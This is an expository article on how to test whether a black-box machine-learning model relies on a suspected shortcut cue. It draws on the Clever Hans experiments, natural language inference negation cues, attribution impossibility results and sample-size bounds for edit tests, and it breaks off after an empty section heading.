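# How to confirm that a black-box model uses a suspected shortcut

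## What it means to say that a model takes a shortcut

A machine-learning model takes a shortcut when its answers depend on a cue that correlates with the right answer in familiar data but does not determine it. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts texts into positive and negative. If its training data contain many admiring film reviews that mention Steven Spielberg, the program may learn to call any text with the word "Spielberg" positive. This rule works well on other film reviews but not on news articles, where the name can appear in any sort of story. Researchers can now produce long lists of suspected shortcuts automatically, but confirming that a particular model uses one of them is harder, especially when they can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

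### Clever Hans

Psychologists in Berlin faced this difficulty in 1904 with a horse named Hans, and their work is perhaps the first well-documented confirmation that a reasoner nobody could look inside was using a shortcut. Hans's owner, a Mr. von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and an alphabet chart. Hans answered questions by tapping out numbers with his right forefoot. He seemed to add, handle fractions, spell and know the calendar, and he answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and a professor of psychology, watched von Osten closely and saw no signal. The commission ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people mistook this for an endorsement of the horse's intelligence.

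Oskar Pfungst, who worked at the city's Psychological Institute, ran the experiments that settled the matter that autumn and reported them in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English translation of his 1907 report. He first tested whether the horse could answer without a questioner who knew the answer. When the questioner knew which numeral was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When only Hans could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference. The trials showed that Hans could not read numerals or add, but they did not show what he was using instead.

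Hans did just as well when the questioner said nothing, so he was not relying on speech. Pfungst then tested vision by fitting him with blinders fifteen centimetres square. With the blinders on, Hans was right in 6% of 35 trials when the questioner stood beside him out of sight, and in 89% of 56 trials when the questioner was in view, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had misled several observers. In 39 of those 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge, and he answered 72% of the 39 correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time without seeing anyone, and vision seemed unnecessary. Hans was also accurate up to three and a half metres from the questioner and never right beyond four and a half, which again suggested that he relied on sight.

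Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten. The questioner bent forward slightly after asking, and jerked his head up a little when the taps reached the expected number. Sceptics suggested that the jerk came after the horse had stopped, so observers timed man and horse with separate stopwatches. The jerk usually came first, though the readings for von Osten were messy. Pfungst got more convincing evidence by giving the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. In 26 such trials the signal came at a number other than the right answer, and the horse followed the signal.

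Pfungst also took the horse's place. Twenty-five people thought of numbers while he tapped with his hand and watched them, and all but two made the same involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimetre. In a further experiment, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and he named the right word in 73% of 350 trials. This answered the objection that such tiny movements could not carry the information, but on its own it would not have shown that the horse used them.

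### Shortcut, cue and black box

The head jerk was the cue, the feature of the input that the suspected shortcut relies on. The shortcut was Hans's rule of tapping until the questioner's head went up. The rule worked whenever the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, as was the case nearly every time anyone had tested him.

Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Haraguchi and colleagues count the rule "worst, therefore negative" as a shortcut in judging product reviews, because a review can mix complaint with praise and one word does not settle the verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), whose system *UNMASK* searches for shortcuts and then tests them, regard words of praise and blame as what the task measures. Under the definition, a model takes a shortcut if it judges the review by "worst" alone, but not if it weighs the word along with the rest of the review.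 Someone still has to decide what makes an answer right before any experiment on the model can begin.

A model is a black box when the investigator can see only its inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as the typical position of outside evaluators, who can send queries and read the outputs but cannot inspect the model's weights or intermediate computations. An investigator who sees only the model's answers will miss any effect that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a fall in its confidence in "contradiction" from 95% to 60%. Access to answer probabilities makes that fall visible. Some models also write out their reasoning before answering, which is called the chain of thought. This text may mention the cue, but it is also an output and may not give the real reason for the answer.

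Definitions of black-box access differ. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include written reasoning in black-box access but put log-probabilities, the usual form of answer probabilities, in an intermediate "grey-box" class with some of the model's internal states. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design. For testing a shortcut, it makes more sense to count log-probabilities as outputs, because they show how strongly the model favours an answer but not how it reached that answer.

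### Three claims about the word "never"

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard task for language models. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "Maria has lived in Lisbon all her life" contradicts "Maria has never lived in Lisbon", entails "Maria has never lived in Oslo", and leaves open whether "Maria has never liked the sea". All three hypotheses contain "never", so the word alone cannot determine the right answer. But a model might answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Saying that a model takes this shortcut can involve up to three claims, each stronger than the one before.

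The weakest is availability, which means that the cue predicts the label in the data, so a model could use it. Ravuru and Srivastava checked this on a sample from MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of NLI examples. Each label made up a third of the pairs in the sample, but when the hypothesis contained one of 21 negation words, such as "never", 53% of the pairs were contradictions. The odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times those for other pairs. (Their introduction gives 2.86 for "never" alone, but in their results the figure belongs to the whole list.) This pattern is a property of the dataset and would exist even if nobody had ever trained a model on it. Pfungst's success in the role of the horse was also evidence of availability.

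A model depends on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything else that matters stays fixed. The second condition is needed because removing a cue can also change the right answer. If "Maria has never lived in Lisbon" contradicts its premise, deleting "never" makes the right answer entailment, so a model that changes its answer to entailment is correct. A fair test would use something like "Maria has yet to live in Lisbon", which drops the word and keeps the contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write edits of this sort and used them to test BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older language models. Removing the negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and both models met the criteria for dependence. Some edits also removed other suspected cues, so negation accounts for at most 7.9 points.

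The same experiment shows that availability does not imply dependence. One pattern combined "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing it shifted BERT's probabilities by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's shift was indistinguishable from zero in all three training runs. Both models had learned from the same data, so the cue was equally available to both. Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, which failed the test on both models. This is weaker evidence because the average shift was 7.4 points, about as large as for the negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

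The strongest claim concerns the internal route, the computation by which the cue leads to the output. For "never", the claim would be that the word triggers "contradiction" directly, without the model comparing the two sentences. A model could depend on the word by another route, for instance by comparing the sentences and misjudging what "never" applies to. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models reason internally, describes what evidence for a route looks like on questions that need two facts in succession, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. When a model takes both steps, researchers can find a representation of the intermediate item, here the director, in its hidden layers. When it uses a shortcut, that representation is absent, and the model passes straight from the film to the spouse.

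The printed answer may be the same in both cases. An investigator with only black-box access cannot make the observation that distinguishes them, and there are proofs that limit how far behaviour can substitute for that observation. Pfungst was in this position too. He learned nothing about what happened in Hans's brain, and he thought it premature to draw conclusions about animal reasoning from brain anatomy. But he established that Hans depended on the head movements, and that was enough to decide whether the horse could do arithmetic.

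### Finding a shortcut and confirming it

Discovery produces a list of suspected shortcuts, and validation tests whether the model depends on them. The two are easy to confuse because a search nearly always returns something. UNMASK began with 625 patterns that a language model had proposed after reading samples of the NLI data, and removing duplicates and faulty entries left 172. Checking each against three labels takes 516 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would pass by chance even if no pattern were related to any label. Ravuru and Srivastava correct for this and require every association to reappear in held-out data.

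These precautions guard against associations that arise by chance. They cannot catch an association that is real in the data but that the model ignores, because the procedure has not yet used the model. The length of the resulting list doesn't mean much either, because the system simply kept the ten best-scoring patterns for NLI and for each of three other datasets. Testing then confirmed nine of the ten NLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

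In each of two collections of film reviews, the search found ten patterns, with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT depended on none of them. The patterns were words of praise and blame, and removing one while keeping the review's overall tone made almost no difference. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the model against the patterns from one collection, accuracy barely changed, from 92.07% to 91.85% or 92.04%, depending on the method.

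Search methods are ordinarily graded against known answers, but no answer key exists for shortcuts. Haraguchi and colleagues point out that making one would require labelling models with the shortcuts they really use, and models are too hard to interpret for that. They instead checked whether their search recovered cues that earlier research had reported, such as "never", and conceded that they could not validate what it found. Recovering known cues gives some reassurance about the method, but it does not confirm the new cues, which are the reason for searching. For example, their list includes "soon" as a cue for the answer "neutral", and agreement with earlier papers about "never" cannot show whether the model depends on "soon".

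A false positive means concluding that a model uses a shortcut when it does not. Its developers may then discard a sound model or waste effort on a repair that leaves the true source of the errors in place. A false negative leaves a real shortcut undetected. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about tests for dangerous capabilities, where missing a danger can lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

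Average accuracy can hide a shortcut and so lead to a false negative. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of online comments with labels for the social groups they mention. The model's overall accuracy was 92.6%, but when comments were grouped by toxicity and the identity they mentioned, its accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Rewriting comments to remove religious keywords, sometimes along with other suspected cues, lowered the probability the model assigned to "toxic" by 43 percentage points. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy could have released a filter that treats the mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity.

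## What inputs and outputs can settle in theory, and what they cannot

An investigator who cannot look inside a model can still choose its inputs. A few well-chosen inputs are enough to answer some questions about shortcuts, but other questions stay open no matter how many queries the investigator sends.

### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose that in a collection of film reviews, every review that mentions Spielberg also contains the phrase "box office", and no review contains only one of the two. Call the name cue A and the phrase cue B. Here are four simple programs that judge whether a review is positive:

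| Cues in the review | Uses A | Uses B | Either is enough | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B only (A removed) | no | yes | yes | no |
| A only (B removed) | yes | no | yes | no |

The collection contains only the first two kinds of review, and all four programs agree on those. A million more reviews from the same source would not separate them. Removing A from a review that has both cues changes the answer of the program that uses A, but not that of the program that uses B. The either-cue program changes its answer only when both cues are removed, so an investigator who removed each cue separately and stopped there would conclude that it uses neither.

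Removing a cue shows only whether the answer requires it, while adding a cue shows whether it is sufficient by itself. Adding one cue at a time therefore misses cues that work only together. If the investigator adds only the name to a review that had neither cue, the either-cue program switches to "yes", but the output of the program that needs both does not change.

Philosophers call the either-cue case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either rock were missing, the other would still have broken the bottle, so asking "would it have happened without this?" identifies neither rock as a cause. Mueller writes about components inside a neural network, but the same reasoning applies to cues in its input. The remedy is to test sets of causes, but the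 number of sets grows quickly. Ten suspected cues form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so researchers who remove several cues jointly have to choose which ones.

Mueller also gives a reason not to worry too much. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference, and in 2024 nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Log-probabilities can reveal a redundant cue when the answers alone do not. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −3 for "positive" and gains 6 for each cue. Its probability of "positive" is 4.7% with neither cue, 95.3% with one and 99.99% with both. When both cues are present, removing one lowers the probability by less than five percentage points and doesn't change the answer, while removing both lowers it by 95 points. But removing just one lowers the log-odds from 9 to 3, which is easy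 to detect.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a version of this experiment with real networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained image classifiers on drawings of simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four was enough to classify every training image correctly. Then they tested the networks on images in which these cues disagreed, such as a shape from one class in the colour of another. All three types of network followed colour almost perfectly. When the test labels followed any other cue, two of the three types did no better than guessing, which is right a third of the time with three classes. The preference for colour was stable over ten training runs.

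The results were less clear for photographs of faces. The networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age, but none of the three cues explained their perfect accuracy on the tied data. Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. A test with mixed inputs can only compare the cues that the tester chooses to vary.

### A stronger edit does not replace a different one

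In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a certain family of models, if two explanations both fit the result of one edit, making that edit larger cannot show which is right. Their example is a model that takes a video of a falling droplet beside a ruler and estimates the droplet's speed. The correct speed is the distance in pixels, times the millimetres per pixel according to the ruler, times the frame rate. The family consists of models whose output is a constant times some power of each of these three inputs. An exponent of 1 means that the model uses the input correctly, and an exponent of 0 means that it ignores it.

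Each edit multiplies the inputs by known factors, and the logarithm of the factor by which the output changes is a weighted sum of the exponents, so each edit gives one linear equation. Three unknown exponents therefore need three independent edits, and in general n inputs need at least n. Relabelling the ruler so that each pixel stands for twice the distance should double the reported speed. If the speed doesn't change, the model may be tracking the droplet without using the ruler, or it may be repeating one number regardless of the video. Multiplying the ruler's scale by 200 instead can't separate these two possibilities, because it gives the same equation. Resizing the whole picture, ruler included, does separate them, because it changes the output of a model that counts pixels without using the scale.

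Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated the score a model could get for reading the ruler's scale without looking at the ruler. Their test used three scales equally often, so a model that always gave the same one could be right a third of the time. The three vision-language models they tested scored at or near zero because they defaulted to round numbers that matched none of the scales. None was distinguishable from the same model when it was told to ignore the video.

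The theorem did not apply to the one model that went through all three kinds of edit. Its responses to two sizes of ruler edit implied exponents of opposite sign, so no single exponent can fit both. The theorem does not cover the either-cue program either. One edit per input is therefore the minimum for models the theorem covers, and other models may need more.

### When a finite experiment can certify a claim

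Suppose the investigator has tested all four kinds of film review and found the either-cue pattern. One program that would produce this pattern looks for the name and searches for the phrase only if the name is missing. Another counts the cues and answers "yes" if the count is at least one. The two programs give the same answer for every possible input and differ only in how they reach it.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give a general law for such situations. An experimenter makes a claim about a system's mechanism, meaning the rule by which one state of the system leads to the next. The experimenter wants a procedure that will wrongly assert the claim with a probability of at most α, such as 5%. What matters is how well the experiment can separate the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. He and colleagues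 measure this with an information distance, D*:

D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the rivals that would make the claim false. Each a is an action the experimenter can take, such as sending one kind of edited input, and w_a is the share of trials that use it. P gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more probable an outcome is under the real mechanism than under the rival, so it measures the evidence in one trial. The "inf" selects the rival with the least evidence against it, and the "max" selects the division of trials that makes this least evidence as large as possible. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the closest rival under the best plan.

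If D* is zero, the available actions cannot separate the real mechanism from every rival, and more trials will not help. Any procedure that respects the error limit will then assert the claim with probability at most α, even though it is true. If D* is positive, a procedure that is certain to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 5%, the natural logarithm is about 3, so if D* is 0.1 per trial, the procedure needs at least about 30 trials on average. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who adapts each trial to earlier results can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

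They constructed two small networks for which behavioural trials have a D* of exactly zero. One is recurrent, meaning that its four units feed back into one another. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in one direction only. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities. The networks differ in integrated information, which for this purpose is a number that depends on the wiring. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. No number of these input-output trials can show that the recurrent network's integrated information is above zero. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20:1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

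The tie holds only for outputs read at that delay, and another delay could break it. Changing the delay doesn't solve the problem in general, because He and colleagues prove that for any delay fixed in advance, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same outputs at that delay. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly shows that a finite set of behavioural tests can leave two hypotheses about a language model equally well supported. Recordings of internal states can distinguish them if the two hypotheses imply systematically different computations, but the paper does not guarantee that the recordings will be enough.

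### Several explanations can fit even an open network

Looking inside a model does not by itself show which algorithm it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 sub-networks that could each compute XOR alone. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

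XOR has four possible input pairs, and changing either bit always changes the answer, so the outputs alone prove that the model depends on both bits. Even full access to the model did not settle how it computes the answer internally.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that somebody would have to show why the problem disappears.

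They also ask whether a unique explanation is needed, since an engineer may be content with any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and allows control over it. Some claims about the inside of a network do not require a unique explanation. He and colleagues tested claims that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, is enough to carry a model's answer on a task. One working set proves such a claim, even if other sets also work. They certified 220 of 223 claims across seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Internal access can therefore settle a precise claim about the route a model takes to its answer, even when nobody can identify a single correct explanation.

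### What attribution scores can miss

Many investigators want only a score for how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, which is simpler than a mechanism. Feature attribution methods produce such scores. SHAP, one of the most popular, replaces features with values from other examples and averages each feature's effect over all combinations of the others. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a path from a neutral input to the real one, so it normally needs access to the model's gradients, whereas SHAP can work from queries alone.

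SHAP can distinguish the two programs in the film-review example. Suppose that half the reviews contain both cues and the other half contain neither, and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For a review with both cues, the program that uses A gets scores of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, while the either-cue program gets 0.25 for each. SHAP can separate them because it queries the program on reviews with only one cue, which the collection lacks.

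This success does not generalise. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some basic questions about a model. These include how the output responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and which change would get a person a better decision. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate parts, the scores for the model are the sums of the scores for those parts.

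Models that respond differently to a feature can give it the same score, even when it is their only feature. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the average output, so nothing else about the model can affect it. Suppose one model outputs the feature's value, another outputs its negative, and a third always outputs 0. If the feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1, each model's average output is 0, so all three give the feature a score of 0 at an input where its value is 0. However, the first model's output rises with the feature, the second's falls, and the third's stays constant.

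The theorems apply to any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, but they do not mean that these methods fail on every model. How the methods perform on real shortcuts has to be tested, and researchers have studied this by planting shortcuts on purpose. Plain gradients fall outside the theorems because they need not add up to the difference from a baseline. But they measure the slope at only one point, and a model can be flat there and steep elsewhere.

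Averaging the size of the scores over many inputs would expose the two models that use the feature. Practitioners often do this and discard features whose average is close to zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that this is also unsafe. They built a model with two input features, where the natural data points form a ring. The output depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring. Because SHAP recombines feature values from different examples, it also queries the model off the ring, and the model's outputs there cancel the feature's effect on the score.

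To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. They prove that a feature scores zero on every such recombined input exactly when the model does not use it on those inputs. For the film reviews, shuffling would create the missing reviews that contain one cue without the other. Shuffling suits tables better than text, because randomly recombined words are mostly nonsense.

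Another theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), covers features so closely correlated that their order of importance can reverse between two equally good training runs. A ranking that places one such feature above the other cannot both stay the same across runs and be correct for each model, so the only alternative is to declare a tie. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. An investigator who has correctly found that a model relies on one feature more than another should therefore test again after retraining.

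Finding which parts of an input matter to a model also takes a minimum number of queries. *The Query Channel* (2026) analyses explanations that come from masking parts of an input, and treats the queries as a communication channel of limited capacity. If 5 out of 100 regions of an image matter, for example, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, and picking out the right one takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers. If the image is divided into 1,000 smaller regions, it takes at least 43. With a fixed number of queries, no method can reliably recover an explanation beyond a certain level of detail, and standard algorithms fail well before that limit.

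### How many edited pairs are enough

Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that an investigator with a concrete question can still answer it by querying the model directly and repeatedly, often better than with an elaborate attribution method. For a suspected shortcut, the investigator can take random inputs, edit the cue in each, and count how often the model's answer changes.

If the edit changes the answer on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one change in n random pairs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for repeated queries. When p is 1%, 299 pairs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, and 100 pairs give only a 63% chance. For the same 95% chance, 59 pairs are enough when p is 5%, and 2,995 are needed when p is 0.1%.

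The same calculation applies when no pair shows a change. After 299 such pairs, the investigator can reject a flip rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. This is a case of the law of He and colleagues. If the model never reacts to the edit, each pair contributes −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005, of evidence against a rival that reacts 1% of the time. Dividing ln 20 by that figure gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299 pairs. But random sampling can never show that the flip rate is exactly zero, and so that the cue never matters, because there are always rivals with a rate still closer to zero, which makes D* zero.

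Claims close to a threshold need many samples for a similar reason. Certifying that an edit changes more than 5% of answers takes at least 145 pairs on average if the true rate is 10%, and about 3,020 if it is 6%. Basing the claim directly on an estimate from a small sample is risky. A study by He and colleagues found that, 38% of the time, estimates from 100 prompts supported claims about circuits that were false by half a percentage point.

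These numbers apply only if the pairs are a random sample of the inputs that matter, the edit changes nothing else important, and the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. The investigator must also be making the right edit. The either-cue program never changes its answer when only one cue is removed, so even 299 million such pairs would not reveal that it uses that cue.

### Which of the three claims is at stake

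These results all concern dependence, not availability. The two-cue table, the rule about independent edits and the 299 pairs show how many edits are needed to establish dependence and how varied they must be. An investigator with black-box access can often meet those requirements. The attribution theorems rule out inferring the model's behaviour from an attribution score, but the investigator can still test that behaviour with direct edits.

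The paired networks and the XOR network concern the internal route, where a black-box investigator may have no experiment to run at any price.

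## Scores computed from a model's ordinary predictions

Editing hundreds of inputs and checking that each edit changed only what it should takes work. Collecting a model's answers to an existing dataset and calculating a proxy score from them takes much less. The score stands in for whether the model uses the cue, which we can't observe. The oldest scores of this kind can be calculated without a model.

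### Words that go with labels

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that give away the answer in MNLI and in SNLI, an older NLI collection whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers had produced both collections by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. For every word and label, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information:

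PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is zero if the word is as common under that label as in the data as a whole, and positive if it is more common. In the MNLI sample described earlier, 53% of pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs, which gives ln(0.53/0.33), or about 0.46. They also added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, is then counted as occurring in contradictions 103 times out of 303, or 34%, so its score is close to zero.

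In MNLI, the words most typical of contradictions included "no", which appeared in 7.6% of them, and "never", in 5.0%. In SNLI they included "sleeping" and "cat". Many SNLI premises describe photos of dogs, and a worker who needs a false sentence can change the dog to a cat. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose, perhaps because the example of a neutral sentence in the workers' instructions had puppies running "to catch a stick".

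These statistics therefore describe the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can exploit those habits, but the calculation involves no model, so it can establish only availability. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed Ravuru and Srivastava's test for dependence. The same limit applies to more complicated patterns. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) used probabilistic grammars to find patterns that counts of single words and word pairs miss. Some of these patterns picked out groups of test examples on which ordinary classifiers fail. Those failures are evidence about models, but they can have several causes.

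### Informative words and relevant words

Word-label statistics also do not show whether a word should affect the answer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy collection of restaurant reviews. Each review consists of a dish, a verb phrase such as "was" or "was not", and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine whether the review is positive.

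Suppose the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein gives positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations (1 − α)/4 each. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, so the dish predicts the label well. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review never changes the review's correct label.

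A word can also be relevant when its PMI is zero. Suppose the collection contains equal numbers of four kinds of review: "was delicious" and "was not disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "was not delicious", which are negative. Half the reviews with "not" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", so each word has a PMI of zero with both labels. A ranking by PMI could therefore put "pizza" at the top and omit "not", even though deleting "not" from any review that contains it reverses the review's meaning. Like each input of the XOR network, each word is relevant but uninformative on its own.

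Eisenstein was replying to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language task is spurious. His example suggests worrying only about words that are informative but irrelevant, and no statistic can identify those without knowledge of the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, similarly distinguish punctuation in a review, which a good model should ignore, from negation, which even an ideal model must use because its effect depends on the context.

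### Scoring the rules a model seems to follow

Haraguchi and colleagues use the model itself to search for cues. They start with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word in a text that matters least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining words are a candidate cue, and together with the answer they form a candidate rule, such as "never, therefore contradiction".

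The method uses gradients to decide which word matters least, so this discovery step needs access to the inside of the model. An investigator who has only answer probabilities could delete each word in turn and watch the probability change, at the cost of many more queries. The scores that follow need only outputs:

g = 100 × (texts with the cue that get the rule's label from the model) / (all texts with the cue)

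Δ = ood_acc − iid_acc

The first score, g, is the rule's generality, or how often the model's answers agree with the rule. The second, iid_acc, is the model's accuracy on in-distribution texts (those from the same source as the training data) to which the rule applies. The third, Δ, is ood_acc, the same accuracy measured on out-of-distribution texts, minus iid_acc. The thresholds are 50% for g, 70% for iid_acc and −0.05 for Δ, which is a fall of five percentage points. When a rule passes all three, the model's answers usually agree with it, and the model's accuracy on texts to which it applies is good in distribution but lower out of distribution.

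For NLI, Haraguchi and colleagues tested a large version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI. Their out-of-distribution data came from the training portion of ANLI, a collection that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. Three of the cues they found scored as follows:

| Cue | Generality g (%) | Change in accuracy Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "never" | 80.3 | −9.0 |
| "soon" | 64.1 | −6.5 |
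| "not" | 55.0 | −55.6 |

Haraguchi and colleagues had no way to validate these finds, so it is worth working out what else could produce the numbers.

### How an unused word can pass

A model can pass all three thresholds for the shortcut "soon, therefore neutral" even if it ignores the word "soon", so that deleting the word would not change any of its answers. People who write neutral hypotheses often invent a future event, such as "The company will soon open a second shop". The model answers "neutral" because the premise mentions no second shop. If 640 of 1,000 hypotheses with "soon" are of this kind and the model gives the rest a different label, then g is 64. If the model is right on 90% of these texts in MNLI but on 83% in ANLI, where the premises are longer, then Δ is −7 points.

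Input reduction would offer some protection against mistaking a word with no effect on the output for a cue, because it should delete such a word early. But an investigator who takes the candidate from someone else's list has only the scores. Input reduction also shows a surviving word's effect only in a fragment, and models may treat fragments differently from sentences. For example, if a model answers "neutral" by default when the hypothesis is almost empty, any word left in it will look like a cue for "neutral".

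The threshold for g is also easy to pass. On the MNLI sample with the negation words, a model that answered every pair correctly would score g = 53 for negation and contradiction. The problem is worse for words of praise and blame. Most reviews containing "worst" are negative, so the rule "worst, therefore negative" will pass for any competent classifier. It would pass even for the BERT model that did not depend on such words in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests with edited film reviews.

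That leaves Δ to separate a shortcut from a sound rule, and Δ depends on how hard the second dataset is. Nie and colleagues made ANLI hard by showing writers a model's probabilities for each label and having them rewrite each hypothesis until the model got it wrong or they ran out of tries. In the second and third rounds, the writers worked against RoBERTa models trained on data that included MNLI, closely related to the model that Haraguchi and colleagues tested. The training portion also includes examples that the model labeled as the writer intended. Nobody else checked these, so some of a later model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

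Haraguchi and colleagues' model had an F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, of 77.8 on the ANLI data. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI gets about 91% on MNLI. So the average score drops by something like 13 points from MNLI to ANLI, whatever words the texts contain. The drops for "never" and "soon" are smaller than that, and only the drop for "not" stands out. Even for "not", the writers may have put the word into sentences that were difficult for other reasons.

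The general drop also varies by model. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested current language models on both collections without training them for the task. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on MNLI and 61.6% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 71.8% on MNLI and 77.9% on ANLI, though on a smaller sample. A threshold of −5 points would flag an average word for OLMo but not for Grok, regardless of how either model uses that word. Subtracting the drop on texts without the cue would be fairer.

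Ravuru and Srivastava use a better score as a first filter, before they edit any text. To screen for negation as a cue for contradiction, they take only pairs whose correct label is not "contradiction" and compare how often the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" with and without a negation word. A perfect model makes no such errors, so it passes however strongly the word and the label are correlated in the data. They still treat a difference as a reason for further testing, not as proof, because texts with the cue may differ in other ways. For example, the model that skips "soon" could still fail this screen. If it tends to label any invented future event neutral, it will make that error more often in sentences with "soon", because those sentences more often describe the future.

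### Comparing a word's importance in two datasets

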